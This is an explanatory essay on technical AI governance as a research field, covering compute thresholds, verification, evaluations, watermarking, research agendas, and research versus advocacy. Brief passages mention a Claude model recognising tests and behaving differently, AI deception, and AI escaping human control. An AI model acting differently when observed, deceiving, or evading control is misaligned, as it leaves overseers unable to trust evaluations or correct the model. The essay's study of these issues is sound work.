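# Technical AI governance as a field of research

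## What AI governance is and where technical questions enter it

AI governance is the set of processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. These decisions range in scale from a company choosing whether to release a model this month or next to rival states negotiating limits on what their laboratories may build. Technical AI governance is the research that supplies technical analysis and tools for this work, such as a way to measure the computation used to develop a model, or a test with a definite result that an inspector can check.

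Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, separated two senses of "governance" in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). The descriptive sense covers the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative sense refers to a good set of such processes, which for Dafoe usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. Technical research bears mostly on effectiveness. For example, a rule legitimately passed by a legislature can still change nothing if nobody can tell who is breaking it.

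### Who governs AI

Regulation is only part of AI governance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists law alongside technical standards, auditing, public procurement, competition policy, safety requirements, the internal procedures of organisations and international cooperation. Many parties therefore govern AI, and they have very different powers.

The companies that develop AI govern it most directly. They decide what to train, which tests to run, who gets access and when to stop. Governments pass laws, buy AI systems, fund research and restrict the sale of chips, and some now run their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Standards bodies, mostly committees of experts from industry, government and universities, set out in detail how to meet requirements.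 International organisations such as the OECD and the United Nations can rarely compel anyone, but they bring governments together and help them agree on facts.

One product of that last sort of work is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" facing everyone on the list. Policymakers who act early may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed. Better measurement would ease the dilemma but not remove it, since some of the risks concern systems that nobody has built yet.

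### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write prose, program a computer and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems each did one job. Each stage of making a frontier model gives governments and auditors something different to inspect or regulate. The following account of those stages draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

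Developers begin by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then clean this data by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to balance topics and sources. Much of this is manual labour.

The next stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power. The model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over weeks or months, the weights come to encode patterns in the data. The work takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People in the field call the chips and the processing they provide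 "compute", and they measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications.

Pre-training yields a base model, which is knowledgeable but awkward to use. Developers refine it in post-training, where they may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct, and penalizes others. They then combine the model with other components to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs.

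A system is deployed when the company or its customers start using it. Each time someone asks it a question, the developer's chips run the trained model, a process called inference. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, after which anyone can download a copy and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

Two features of AI development shape much of the research. First, chips are easier for a government to track than model weights, because chips are scarce and costly physical objects, while weights are a file that a thief can copy. Second, since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. "Reasoning" systems, for instance, generate long intermediate steps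 before they answer. A rule based on the size of the initial training run therefore captures less of what makes a model capable than it once did.

### Evaluations, audits, standards and alignment

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a few hundred questions about virology, or ask it to break into a mock computer network, and score the results. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the international report, lists capability evaluations, threat modelling (working out in advance who could cause harm and how) and incident reporting as practices that work best when layered.

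Evaluations already influence decisions. Several developers released recent models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out many of the complications of real tasks. Regulators therefore cannot translate a benchmark score into a fixed amount of real-world benefit or harm.

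In an audit, an outside party checks a developer against stated criteria. An audit is broader than a model test because it can cover matters that no such test would reveal, such as whether the company protects its weights from theft or follows its own safety policy. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessment today consists mostly of capability tests on models, run by a few specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and a small number of government agencies. The paper proposes assessing the whole organisation instead, including its security, platform controls and internal governance.

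Criteria often come from a technical standard, an agreed document that sets out how to meet or measure a requirement. For example, a law might require "adequate" cybersecurity, and a standard would list the controls that count as adequate and describe how to test each one, so that two auditors assessing the same company would reach roughly the same verdict.

Alignment research, unlike governance research, studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) used the broader term "AI safety" for work on the technical questions of how to build AI, and "governance" for work on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. An alignment researcher may try to train a model that does not deceive its users. A governance researcher would want to know how a regulator, a customer or a rival state could find out whether the developer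 had succeeded, and what would give the developer reason to try. The two fields overlap because both need good tests of how models behave, but completely solving either problem would leave much of the other unsolved.

### A rule and the technical questions behind it

Suppose a law places duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is the highest threshold now in regulation, according to *Summary* (2026), a digest of papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To apply this law, someone has to count the operations used in training.

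If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to reach the 10^26-operation threshold. A developer with 30,000 such chips would reach it in a little over three months.

The developer has all these quantities in its own records, but it still needs to know whether to include abandoned training runs, post-training, and the computation another model used to generate artificial training data. Two honest engineers could arrive at different totals for the same model, and near the threshold the difference would decide whether the law applies. So the count needs a definition, and writing a workable one takes knowledge of how training is done.

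The result then needs verification, which means establishing that another party's claim about its AI development or use is true. A regulator that receives the figure "8 × 10^25" has only the claim of a company with a motive to stay under the threshold. The regulator could ask for the logs, but the company could edit them, and the full records of a training run contain some of the company's most valuable secrets. Observing the data centre from outside reveals little, because the same chips can train a model, run a finished one or simulate the weather. Verification is much harder between hostile states that won't let each other's inspectors near their machines.

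Whatever one thinks of the threshold, it is hard to find out whether anyone obeys the law. This difficulty is common. According to *Technical Infrastructure for AI Oversight*, from the European think tank interface, regulators and AI companies often lack the technical tools to carry out policies that exist on paper. Its examples include tools for monitoring what models can do, finding problematic training data and halting dangerous AI activity.

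### How the field got its name

The field of AI governance was named before its technical branch. In 2018 GovAI published Dafoe's research agenda, which defined the AI governance problem as finding global norms, policies and institutions that would give advanced AI the best chance of being developed and used for good. Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, described the field as "in its infancy". The agenda concentrated on extreme risks: entrenched totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems misaligned with human values, and competition intense enough to erode the competitors' original values.

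Dafoe divided the subject into a "technical landscape", "AI politics" and "AI ideal governance", and compared them to three tasks needed to build a city. The first is to study the price and strength of steel. The second is to understand what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in each other's way. The third is to draw up a plan of the best city they could build together.

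Dafoe's agenda focuses on social and political questions overall, but about half of its main text covers the technical landscape. Most of that half is about understanding and forecasting AI, including how fast it might advance, which capabilities might arrive together, and how hard it would be to make safe. The answers would inform political analysis, but few of the questions require anyone to build a technical tool. One question closer to the later field of technical AI governance is how far outsiders would be able to observe the characteristics of safe AI, which they would need to do for "(non-intrusive) external oversight and verification agreements".

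By 2024 governments were writing rules for AI, and the lack of technical tools had become a practical problem. That June, *Position Paper* (2024), subtitled as a call for "technical research and talent", pointed to significant gaps between what governments hoped to do and the technical means they had for doing it. Within weeks, Reuel and Bucknall (2024) and many co-authors released a catalogue of open problems, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in April 2025. In a short talk of the same title, given a week before the catalogue's planned release, Bucknall (2024) said that technical AI governance could be defined in several ways and that he and his co-authors had settled on one. He also disclaimed "techno-solutionism", since in his view technical work serves political and social solutions and cannot replace them.

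The label was already in use by then. Lisa Thiergart had founded a Technical Governance Team at MIRI in February 2024. MIRI works on ways to halt the development of more capable AI by international agreement, which influences the problems its team picks, but the label has spread well beyond people who want a halt. GovAI lists technical governance, AI economics and US-China relations among its areas of expertise in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. The Cambridge fellowship ERA:AI (2026) has a separate track for technical governance, alongside "AI Governance" and "Technical AI Safety", in a ten-week programme due to start in January 2027.

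It is hard to say how many people do this work, and the available figures are indirect. An undated team page from MIRI names three researchers and a former lead. The six papers that MIRI took to a 2026 workshop list nine authors in total, only two of them from that page, so even this one team's work involves people outside its staff list. Brewer and Barnett (2025) announced a "small" MIRI fellowship of eight weeks at $1,200 a week, partly to find permanent staff. Their sample projects ranged from detecting AI training on monitored chips to studying the US President's legal powers to halt AI development, which is "technical" only in a broad sense. MIRI held the fellowship in summer 2026 and has since said that it does not currently plan another in the near future.

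The field looks somewhat larger when judged by its meetings. A Washington conference on technical work for AI policy drew more than 150 researchers, other experts and policymakers in mid-2025, according to its organiser, FAR.AI (2025). That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main scientific meetings in AI, hosted the first workshop under the field's own name. Its programme, *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025), lists some 27 groups of authors besides the organisers. A second workshop followed in Seoul in 2026, when places were scarcer and ICML accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals (ICML, 2026). In their proposal for it, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei wrote that the field still lacked "a consistent, dedicated venue" for its research.

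## What counts as technical AI governance

Reuel and Bucknall define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Nearly every word of this definition affects which research counts.

"Technical" covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. An engineer who designs a chip that can prove its location is doing technical work, and so is a statistician who estimates how much computation went into a model. A lawyer who drafts a requirement to report that computation is doing non-technical AI governance work. Reuel and Bucknall class politics, economics, law and philosophy as non-technical, and they treat technical AI governance as one part of AI governance.

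"Governance" has the same broad meaning as above, so software that helps a developer keep its own promises counts, as does software for a state inspector. "Analysis" includes work such as forecasting how fast video generators will improve, and "tools" includes programs that flag generated video.

Research belongs to the field mainly because it supports governance, whatever its scientific interest. Reuel and Bucknall contrast this instrumental view with sociotechnical research, which studies society and technology as a single system. They see a parallel in finance, where tools that support regulation and oversight are called "regulatory technology" and "supervisory technology".

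Governance can be "effective", as Reuel and Bucknall's definition requires, and still be unjust. Hardware that shows a regulator who is training the largest models could also help a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. Reuel and Bucknall give this example and warn that such tools need careful management, but their definition doesn't exclude them. That is probably the right choice, since a monitoring chip is still governance technology even if a bad government buys it.

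### Three functions, followed through one example

According to Reuel and Bucknall, technical work can help governance in three ways: it can identify where someone needs to act, inform the choice of what to do, and enhance the options by making new ones workable. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) can illustrate all three.

Identifying a need means connecting a technical development to a social problem. For example, a researcher who follows progress in video generation may see that convincing fake footage will soon be cheap to make, and can warn a legislature before it becomes common.

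If the legislature decides to act, it could require AI companies to watermark their output with a hidden signal that people cannot perceive but a program can detect. It could encourage camera makers and publishers to attach verifiable data about origin to authentic footage. Or it could rely on detectors that look for traces of AI in unmarked material. Choosing well requires technical information, much of which is discouraging. Watermarks work better in images and audio than in text, and a forger may be able to fake them. Anyone can strip the attached data from a file. Detectors have sometimes performed poorly in independent tests, and detection will get harder as generators improve.

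Policymakers have sometimes chosen policies before they had this information. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, recalled that watermarking had been "a massive thing" in policy circles a couple of years earlier, although nobody was sure that a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. He also doubted that its advocates had settled what it was for, especially in text, which a user can reword. Some of the enthusiasm became law in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which includes provisions on detecting AI-generated media that Reuel and Bucknall judged impossible to implement with the tools of the time.

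Enhancing the options would mean building a watermark that survives such attempts and that only one particular model could have produced. The duty to watermark would then be enforceable, and an investigator could trace a harmful video to the model that made it. Someone would still have to decide how a detector should treat a genuine photograph retouched with an AI tool, which Reuel and Bucknall list as an open problem and which is only partly technical.

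The functions need not come in this order, and one piece of research can serve one of them while failing at another. For example, a proof that no watermark of a certain kind can be robust does not give engineers anything to build, but it would give a legislature a reason not to require one.

Information also flows from officials to engineers. Bucknall describes setting compute thresholds as a back-and-forth process. Technical experts propose which computation to count. Policymakers look at which models each proposal would cover, and may realise that they only wanted to cover a handful. The experts then revise their proposals. He also describes policy as becoming more concrete as it moves from broad aims to regulation to standards, with more technical detail needed at each step.

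### The grid of capacities and targets

Reuel and Bucknall arrange the field's problems in a grid of four "targets" and six "capacities". The targets are the parts of AI that people may want to govern: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The capacities are the things people need to be able to do. They list 101 example research questions, and the table gives a reworded one for each capacity.

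| Capacity | What it allows | An example research question |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | How can testers find the blind spots in their evaluations? |
| Access | Studying a system or its data from outside, at an acceptable cost to privacy | How can researchers learn from records of people's chats with an AI system without exposing those people? |
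| Verification | Checking claims about a system | How can anyone confirm that a company has deployed the same version of a model that the auditor examined? |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | How could a chip destroy itself when someone tampers with it? |
| Operationalization | Turning ethical principles and legal requirements into technical procedures and standards | Which properties of a system, if any, indicate risk reliably enough for regulators to target them? |
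| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development, its uses and its impacts change | What information would an assessor need to work out a system's environmental impact? |

Assessment, access, verification and security each meet all four targets. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cut across the targets, so they have no separate cells.

The data column illustrates how the cells differ. Assessing a dataset means finding what should not be in it. Social security numbers are easy to find because they follow a pattern that software can search for. Copyright infringement is harder to identify because someone has to judge how much similarity is too much. Removing illegal material can also help people find it. LAION-5B, a large public dataset, consists of the web addresses of images and descriptive data. If its maintainers deleted the addresses of illegal images, anyone could compare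 the old list with the new one and learn where those images were.

Access concerns how to let outsiders do this work without giving them the whole dataset. Reuel and Bucknall point to OpenSAFELY, a platform that lets academics analyse patients' health records where they are stored, without seeing the raw records. Others can see how the academics use the platform.

Even if the auditor finds the dataset clean, the developer could have trained the model on a different one. Verification would link the audited dataset to the model, and a protocol that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 partly does this. But it can miss small additions of harmful data, and it requires the developer to reveal its data, weights and code to the verifier, which few companies would want to do. Finally, security covers attackers who try to extract training data from a finished model. Blocking word-for-word repetition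 does not solve this, because the model can still output the same information in slightly different words.

Reuel and Bucknall do not claim that the capacities are exhaustive or that they never overlap. They accept that some of the goals conflict, since broad access to a system can make it harder to secure, and they do not expect any single regime to use every solution. Their grid is not ordered by importance, so a hardware engineer can look up in a table which problems suit her skills, but not which are most urgent.

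One policy problem can also need work in several cells at once. Bucknall's example was the shortage of information outside AI companies. He showed scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates developers on what they disclose. On average, developers scored about 89 per cent for reporting capabilities, but 47 for risks, 31 for mitigations and 15 for impacts. A law could require companies to disclose more about impacts, but Bucknall suspects the score is low partly because the companies themselves know little, since nobody has a good way to measure impacts. If he is right, a disclosure rule would achieve little until research on assessment produced better measures.

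### What Reuel and Bucknall leave out

Reuel and Bucknall's largest exclusion is technical work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of AI systems, or deals with related ethical concerns. They call this work highly relevant to governance, but leave it out because they see the field's aim as helping people govern AI systems, not making the systems themselves safer.

A footnote to the definition softens the exclusion. It says that the definition may include some measures that directly improve a system's performance, safety or robustness, but that the paper considers them only where they support governance. A safety technique can therefore be included if someone can explain how it supports governance.

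How much work this brings back in depends on how broadly one reads "support", and Reuel and Bucknall read it fairly broadly. They include a whole chapter on security because weak security makes rules easier to subvert, though they admit that security is one of the areas closest to AI safety. They treat training a model to withstand malicious inputs as a related but separate area of research, but they count detecting those inputs while the model is in use, partly because a record of how often attacks happen can inform later decisions. The distinction is defensible, but a researcher working on such attacks might do both kinds of work in the same week.

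Governments' own use of AI is also out of scope. A tax office that uses a model to spot fraud is governing with AI, whereas the field is about governing AI. On a strict reading, the field also excludes AI used to defend against harm from AI, because it doesn't help anyone make or enforce decisions about AI. A program that finds and repairs software flaws before an attacker's AI can exploit them would therefore fall outside the field, even though it reduces the damage AI does and a government might sensibly pay for it instead of writing another rule.

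### Two other maps of the field

MIRI's Technical Governance Team organises its research questions very differently. Its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, groups them under four ways the world's governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development, and at some point use them to halt frontier work together. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" is a world much like that of 2025. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow AI development by sabotaging one another's projects or threatening to. The team favours "Off Switch and Halt" and considers the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three.

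Arranging questions by scenario changes how important each one looks. The grid lists the problem of proving a chip's location under verification and compute, and gives it the same weight as neighbouring problems. In MIRI's favoured scenario, the problem matters a great deal, because nobody can confirm that chips have stopped running without knowing where they are, although inspectors visiting data centres could do some of the same job. In a light-touch scenario, the same research might mainly help catch smugglers.

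MIRI's map therefore helps a researcher decide what to do first, which the grid does not. But the order depends on the team's judgement of what is likely and desirable, and someone who thinks a halt is unworkable would rank the same questions differently. That person could still use the grid, since Reuel and Bucknall avoid taking a position on which policies are desirable. MIRI also uses "technical governance" more broadly than they do. Its agenda covers treaties and institutions as well as chips, because an off switch needs all three.

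*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws the boundary in yet another place. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped draw up this research agenda around a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. It is restricted to technical safety research and excludes AI policy research, but it still contains a good deal about governance. Its headings are risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience, and it includes tools for regulators as well as tools for developers. The control section, for instance, covers both chips that can attest to what they are running and methods for checking that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The risk assessment section covers both secure infrastructure for outside auditors and research on whether AI systems might escape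 human control.

The same chip research thus counts as governance research in the earlier catalogue and as safety research in the Singapore document. Casper is the third-named author of the earlier catalogue, and Bucknall and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, contributed to both works, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a dispute between two groups. Reuel and Bucknall started by asking what technical researchers could do for the people who govern AI, while the Singapore contributors asked what research would make AI more trustworthy. A tool for regulators can serve both purposes.

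Casper and Mindermann also highlight "areas of mutual interest", where rivals could share research without giving up much competitive advantage. These areas fall on both sides of the boundary. A shared filter that keeps weapons instructions and child abuse images out of training data changes the model itself, while hardware that lets countries check each other's commitments changes only what outsiders can know.

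These works use the word "verification" differently. Reuel and Bucknall use it to mean checking claims about AI systems, often claims that one party makes to another. Casper and Mindermann use it in the engineering sense, in which a developer verifies a system by showing that it meets its specification. A company could do that thoroughly and still have no way to convince a foreign government that the system meets its specification.

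### Hard cases on the border with alignment research

Casper and Mindermann observe that definitions of alignment vary and conflict. They add that much research in practice aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists know so little about a model's goals or values. The obvious way to distinguish this work from governance research is by purpose, since alignment researchers want to improve the system, while governance researchers want to help somebody make or enforce a decision about it. This test is easier to apply in some cases than in others.

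To evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, a tester might ask it for help with virology. Casper and Mindermann cite research in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols in that field. A developer may run the test to see whether its model refuses dangerous requests, and retrain the model if it does not. The same developer may also have to run such tests by law, because Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These two uses differ clearly enough in purpose. But even the developer's private use would hardly fall under the exclusion for work that directly improves safety, because the test itself does not change the model.

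Technical AI governance is harder to separate from alignment research when a model can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in one Claude model that it did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of alignment. A regulator who wants to rely on such a test needs to know why the model behaves differently when observed, which alignment researchers are also studying. This governance problem cannot be solved without alignment research, whatever the purpose of the person studying it.

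Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, such as which internal patterns correspond to which concepts. An auditor might use it to look for a capability that ordinary questioning has not revealed. A developer might use the same method to find a pattern linked to deception and suppress it. Reuel and Bucknall list the auditor's use among their open problems, because external testing can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one. They add that evaluators had barely tried such methods. A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported that some developers use them to supplement alignment evaluations, though it remains unclear whether they work better than simpler techniques.

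The audit and the repair can be classified by purpose, but most of the research that made them possible can't be, because someone who develops a better way to read a model's internal patterns usually doesn't know who will use it. It seems more sensible to say that this research serves both fields than to classify it by the researcher's intentions.

Models that resist harmful modification are a more awkward case. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and a few examples may be enough to remove its safeguards. Researchers therefore try to make models hard to adapt to harmful tasks but easy to adapt to harmless ones. Casper and Mindermann describe one promising result, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model resisted learning the material through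 fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after pre-training. The leading methods that try to permanently remove knowledge from a trained model withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Work of this kind directly makes a system more robust, which is almost exactly what Reuel and Bucknall say they exclude. They include it anyway because it would widen the choice of safe ways to release a model. But a developer with no interest in regulation would also want to publish the weights without helping anyone do harm, so purpose cannot decide this case. It is not a clear case of alignment either, because someone who downloads the model and retrains it to do harm is a user, and the model is meant to fail to do what this user intends.

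"Machine unlearning" is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data, or a particular piece of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A regulator might, for example, order a company to remove a patient's medical records from a model when retraining on cleaned data would be very expensive. Unlearning may remove too little, so that the model still outputs the records when someone asks in another language, or it may remove harmless knowledge as well. Reuel and Bucknall list unlearning as a possible remedy where a developer has trained on data it should not have used. Casper and Mindermann discuss it as a way to avoid hazardous capabilities by making a model less able to help with biological weapons, and report that making it robust has been persistently difficult.

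The order requires removing the records and confirming that they are gone. Confirmation is clearly governance work, since the regulator has to decide whether the company has complied. Removal uses algorithms that safety researchers may have written for another purpose, and the order gives those algorithms a role in governance without changing them. One could reasonably include removal in technical AI governance or leave it out.

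It may help to classify research by who must be convinced by its results. A developer may accept an unlearning method after testing it in-house. A regulator, or anyone deciding whether a modification-resistant model is safe to publish, needs evidence that holds up even if the developer has been careless or dishonest. Producing that evidence is governance research, even when the technique came from a safety laboratory. Basic interpretability research still falls partly under both governance and safety, which is probably correct.

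### Whether institutional design fits

Institutional design concerns how to build the bodies that govern AI, including who appoints the inspectors, who pays them, and who can overrule them. A definition limited to science, mathematics and engineering seems to exclude it. Reuel and Bucknall do not list organisational processes among their targets because, they say, these mostly raise non-technical problems. They concede that regulators could treat such processes as targets in their own right.

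Some institutional problems, however, are partly mathematical. Suppose that several countries want to train a model together, but none of them trusts the others to run it alone. Reuel and Bucknall describe a proposal to split the model's weights so that each party holds a different share and the model runs only if everyone agrees. This in effect gives every party a veto, which cryptographers can help design. Whether the veto holds depends on how much computation one party would need to rebuild the whole model from its own share. Even the best methods for running a model in encrypted form also make it about a hundred times slower. Another partly mathematical problem on their list is how to divide public computing resources fairly among researchers.

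Work of this kind will not settle how to pay inspectors or protect them from dismissal. Reuel and Bucknall classify economics as non-technical, although economists use mathematics to study incentives and a broad reading of "related fields" could include them. Institutional design as a whole therefore does not fit their definition, though parts of it do.

Casper and Mindermann also draw this line differently. They exclude policy research but include the study of organisations, because when a company discovers alarming behaviour in its model, the danger depends largely on what the company does next. Its staff might escalate the finding at once, or play it down and turn to other priorities. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long studied such failures as part of safety. The technical tools in the grid similarly depend on organisations. For example, a certificate showing that a company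 has deployed the model its auditor examined provides little assurance if the company can choose an auditor who never fails anyone.

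## How the research differs from policy advocacy

An engineer who shows that a chip can report its location produces a finding that both sides in a dispute over export controls can use, while a campaigner who wants Congress to require such chips is taking a side. Much work falls between research and advocacy, and the same people often do more than one kind.

Policy research is the study of which rules or institutions would serve a given goal, and what their drawbacks would be. Policy advocacy is work to get a particular rule or decision adopted. Policy development comes between them and turns a plan into a recommendation a policymaker could act on.

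### From strategy research to implementation

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) arranges AI governance work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. It describes people motivated by the very long-term effects of AI, but the stages apply more widely.

Strategy research looks for high-level goals. It includes forecasting, because slowly training a large field of experts makes less sense if very powerful AI will arrive soon. Tactics research looks for plans that would achieve those goals. Policy development settles the precise request and its wording. Advocacy is trying to get the policy put into practice, which includes working out who should make the request, to whom and when. Civil servants or companies then implement the policy. Policy research, as defined above, covers strategy, tactics and the analytical part of policy development.

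Work at later stages of the spectrum can also inform earlier ones. Someone who meets officials to promote a proposal may learn that the officials have no authority over the matter, in which case the proposal needs redrafting. Clarke adds that details are often critical, since a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless.

Technical governance work appears at several of these stages. Forecasting how much compute developers will use is strategy research. Clarke's examples of tactics research include *Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims*, which covers practices that would let outsiders hold developers to their claims. This kind of work is now called verification. Turning a legal duty into a test is policy development, and the software an inspector runs is part of implementation. Only advocacy falls wholly outside Reuel and Bucknall's definition of the field, because a campaign is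 neither technical analysis nor a tool.

Tools are hard to place on Clarke's spectrum, along which people refine an idea about what to do until someone does it. A tamper-resistant chip is not such an idea, and officials with quite different policies could use the same chip.

### Three tests

One difference between research and advocacy is that research produces a finding or a tool, such as a measurement of how often a watermark survives cropping, while advocacy produces a position, such as "Parliament should require watermarks". The distinction is rough, because policy researchers often make recommendations and advocates sometimes fund honest measurements.

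Research and advocacy also have different standards of success. A verification method succeeds as research if it catches cheats, even if no government adopts it, whereas an advocate fails if everyone ignores a sound proposal. Researchers do care about adoption. Clarke cites Dafoe's "product model" of research, in which work has its effect when people use its results to make better decisions. But if someone shows that a verification method doesn't work, its inventor has failed as a researcher, even if many governments have adopted it.

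The most revealing test is whether the author would publish a result that hurt their cause. A researcher who strongly supports a treaty may find that inspectors cannot detect the main way of breaking it, and she should publish that anyway. An advocate must not lie, but has no duty to make the other side's case. Outsiders cannot see the results an organisation has withheld, so they can only check whether it has previously published results that hurt its cause.

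### What counts as lobbying for an American charity

Many think tanks in the United States are charities, so the law limits how much they can lobby. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), an organisation generally cannot have charitable tax status under section 501(c)(3) if attempting to influence legislation is a substantial part of its activities. To decide what is substantial, the IRS considers, among other things, how much money the organisation spends on lobbying and how much time its staff and volunteers give to it.

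Charities can instead choose a test based only on spending. Under the regulation for that test, eCFR's *§ 56.4911-2 Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a message to a legislator is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is "grass roots" lobbying only if it also encourages readers to act, for instance by giving them a senator's telephone number. An article that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage is not grass roots lobbying if it doesn't encourage readers to act.

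There is an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study or research". According to Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018), such work may express a view on legislation if it discusses the facts fully and fairly enough for the public to form an independent conclusion. The example is a study of the advantages and disadvantages of investing in alternative fuels. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the exception more strictly. An analysis may conclude that legislation is appropriate, but when the charity distributes the findings, it must not advocate a law to implement them.

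The regulation's examples resemble technical governance work. In one, an organisation writes a safety code for electrical wiring and sells it to the public. Electricians use it widely, and several states make it law. Researching and printing the code does not count as lobbying, because the main purpose was public safety, but whatever the organisation spends on pressing state legislators to adopt it does. A developer of AI safety standards could divide its budget in the same way.

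How a charity later uses a report can also change how the law treats it. Suppose a charity sends 50 people a report that takes a view on a bill and does not qualify as nonpartisan analysis. Two months later, it sends the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Any preparation costs paid in the six months before the appeal then also count as lobbying expenditure, unless there is evidence that the charity had another main purpose. The regulation's test of purpose is to compare how widely the charity distributed the report with and without the appeal.

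This legal line does not fully separate research from advocacy. "Legislation" excludes the actions of executive agencies, so a charity can press an agency to change a rule without lobbying. For example, MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists the team's comments on a proposed federal rule that would require AI developers to report to the government. Those comments are an attempt to influence policy, but not legislation. Bolder Advocacy also recommends the research exception to nonprofits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

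### Issue advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke drew another distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007), based on how experts affect the range of choices open to decision-makers. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range, usually to one favoured option, while an honest broker tries to widen or at least clarify it so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

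For example, officials might ask how to stop the smuggling of AI chips. An issue advocate would recommend chips that verify their own location. An honest broker would present that option alongside customs inspections, a sales registry and doing nothing, and would describe the drawbacks of each.

Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. His distinction also covers a case that the three tests can miss, in which an accurate and candid study narrows the choice by examining only one option. American law would let a charity argue for that option after giving a fair account of the facts, which in Pielke's terms would make the charity an open issue advocate.

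### Four documents

The verification chapter of Reuel and Bucknall's catalogue surveys methods for checking claims about training data, chips, models and audits. It lists unsolved problems without claiming that solutions are feasible. If somebody proved that one of the methods could never work, the survey would need an update but would not have failed. The chapter is research by all three tests, and fairly close to honest brokering. According to the authorship note, most of the named authors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper, which also fits this reading.

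Signing an open letter, by contrast, is an endorsement. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

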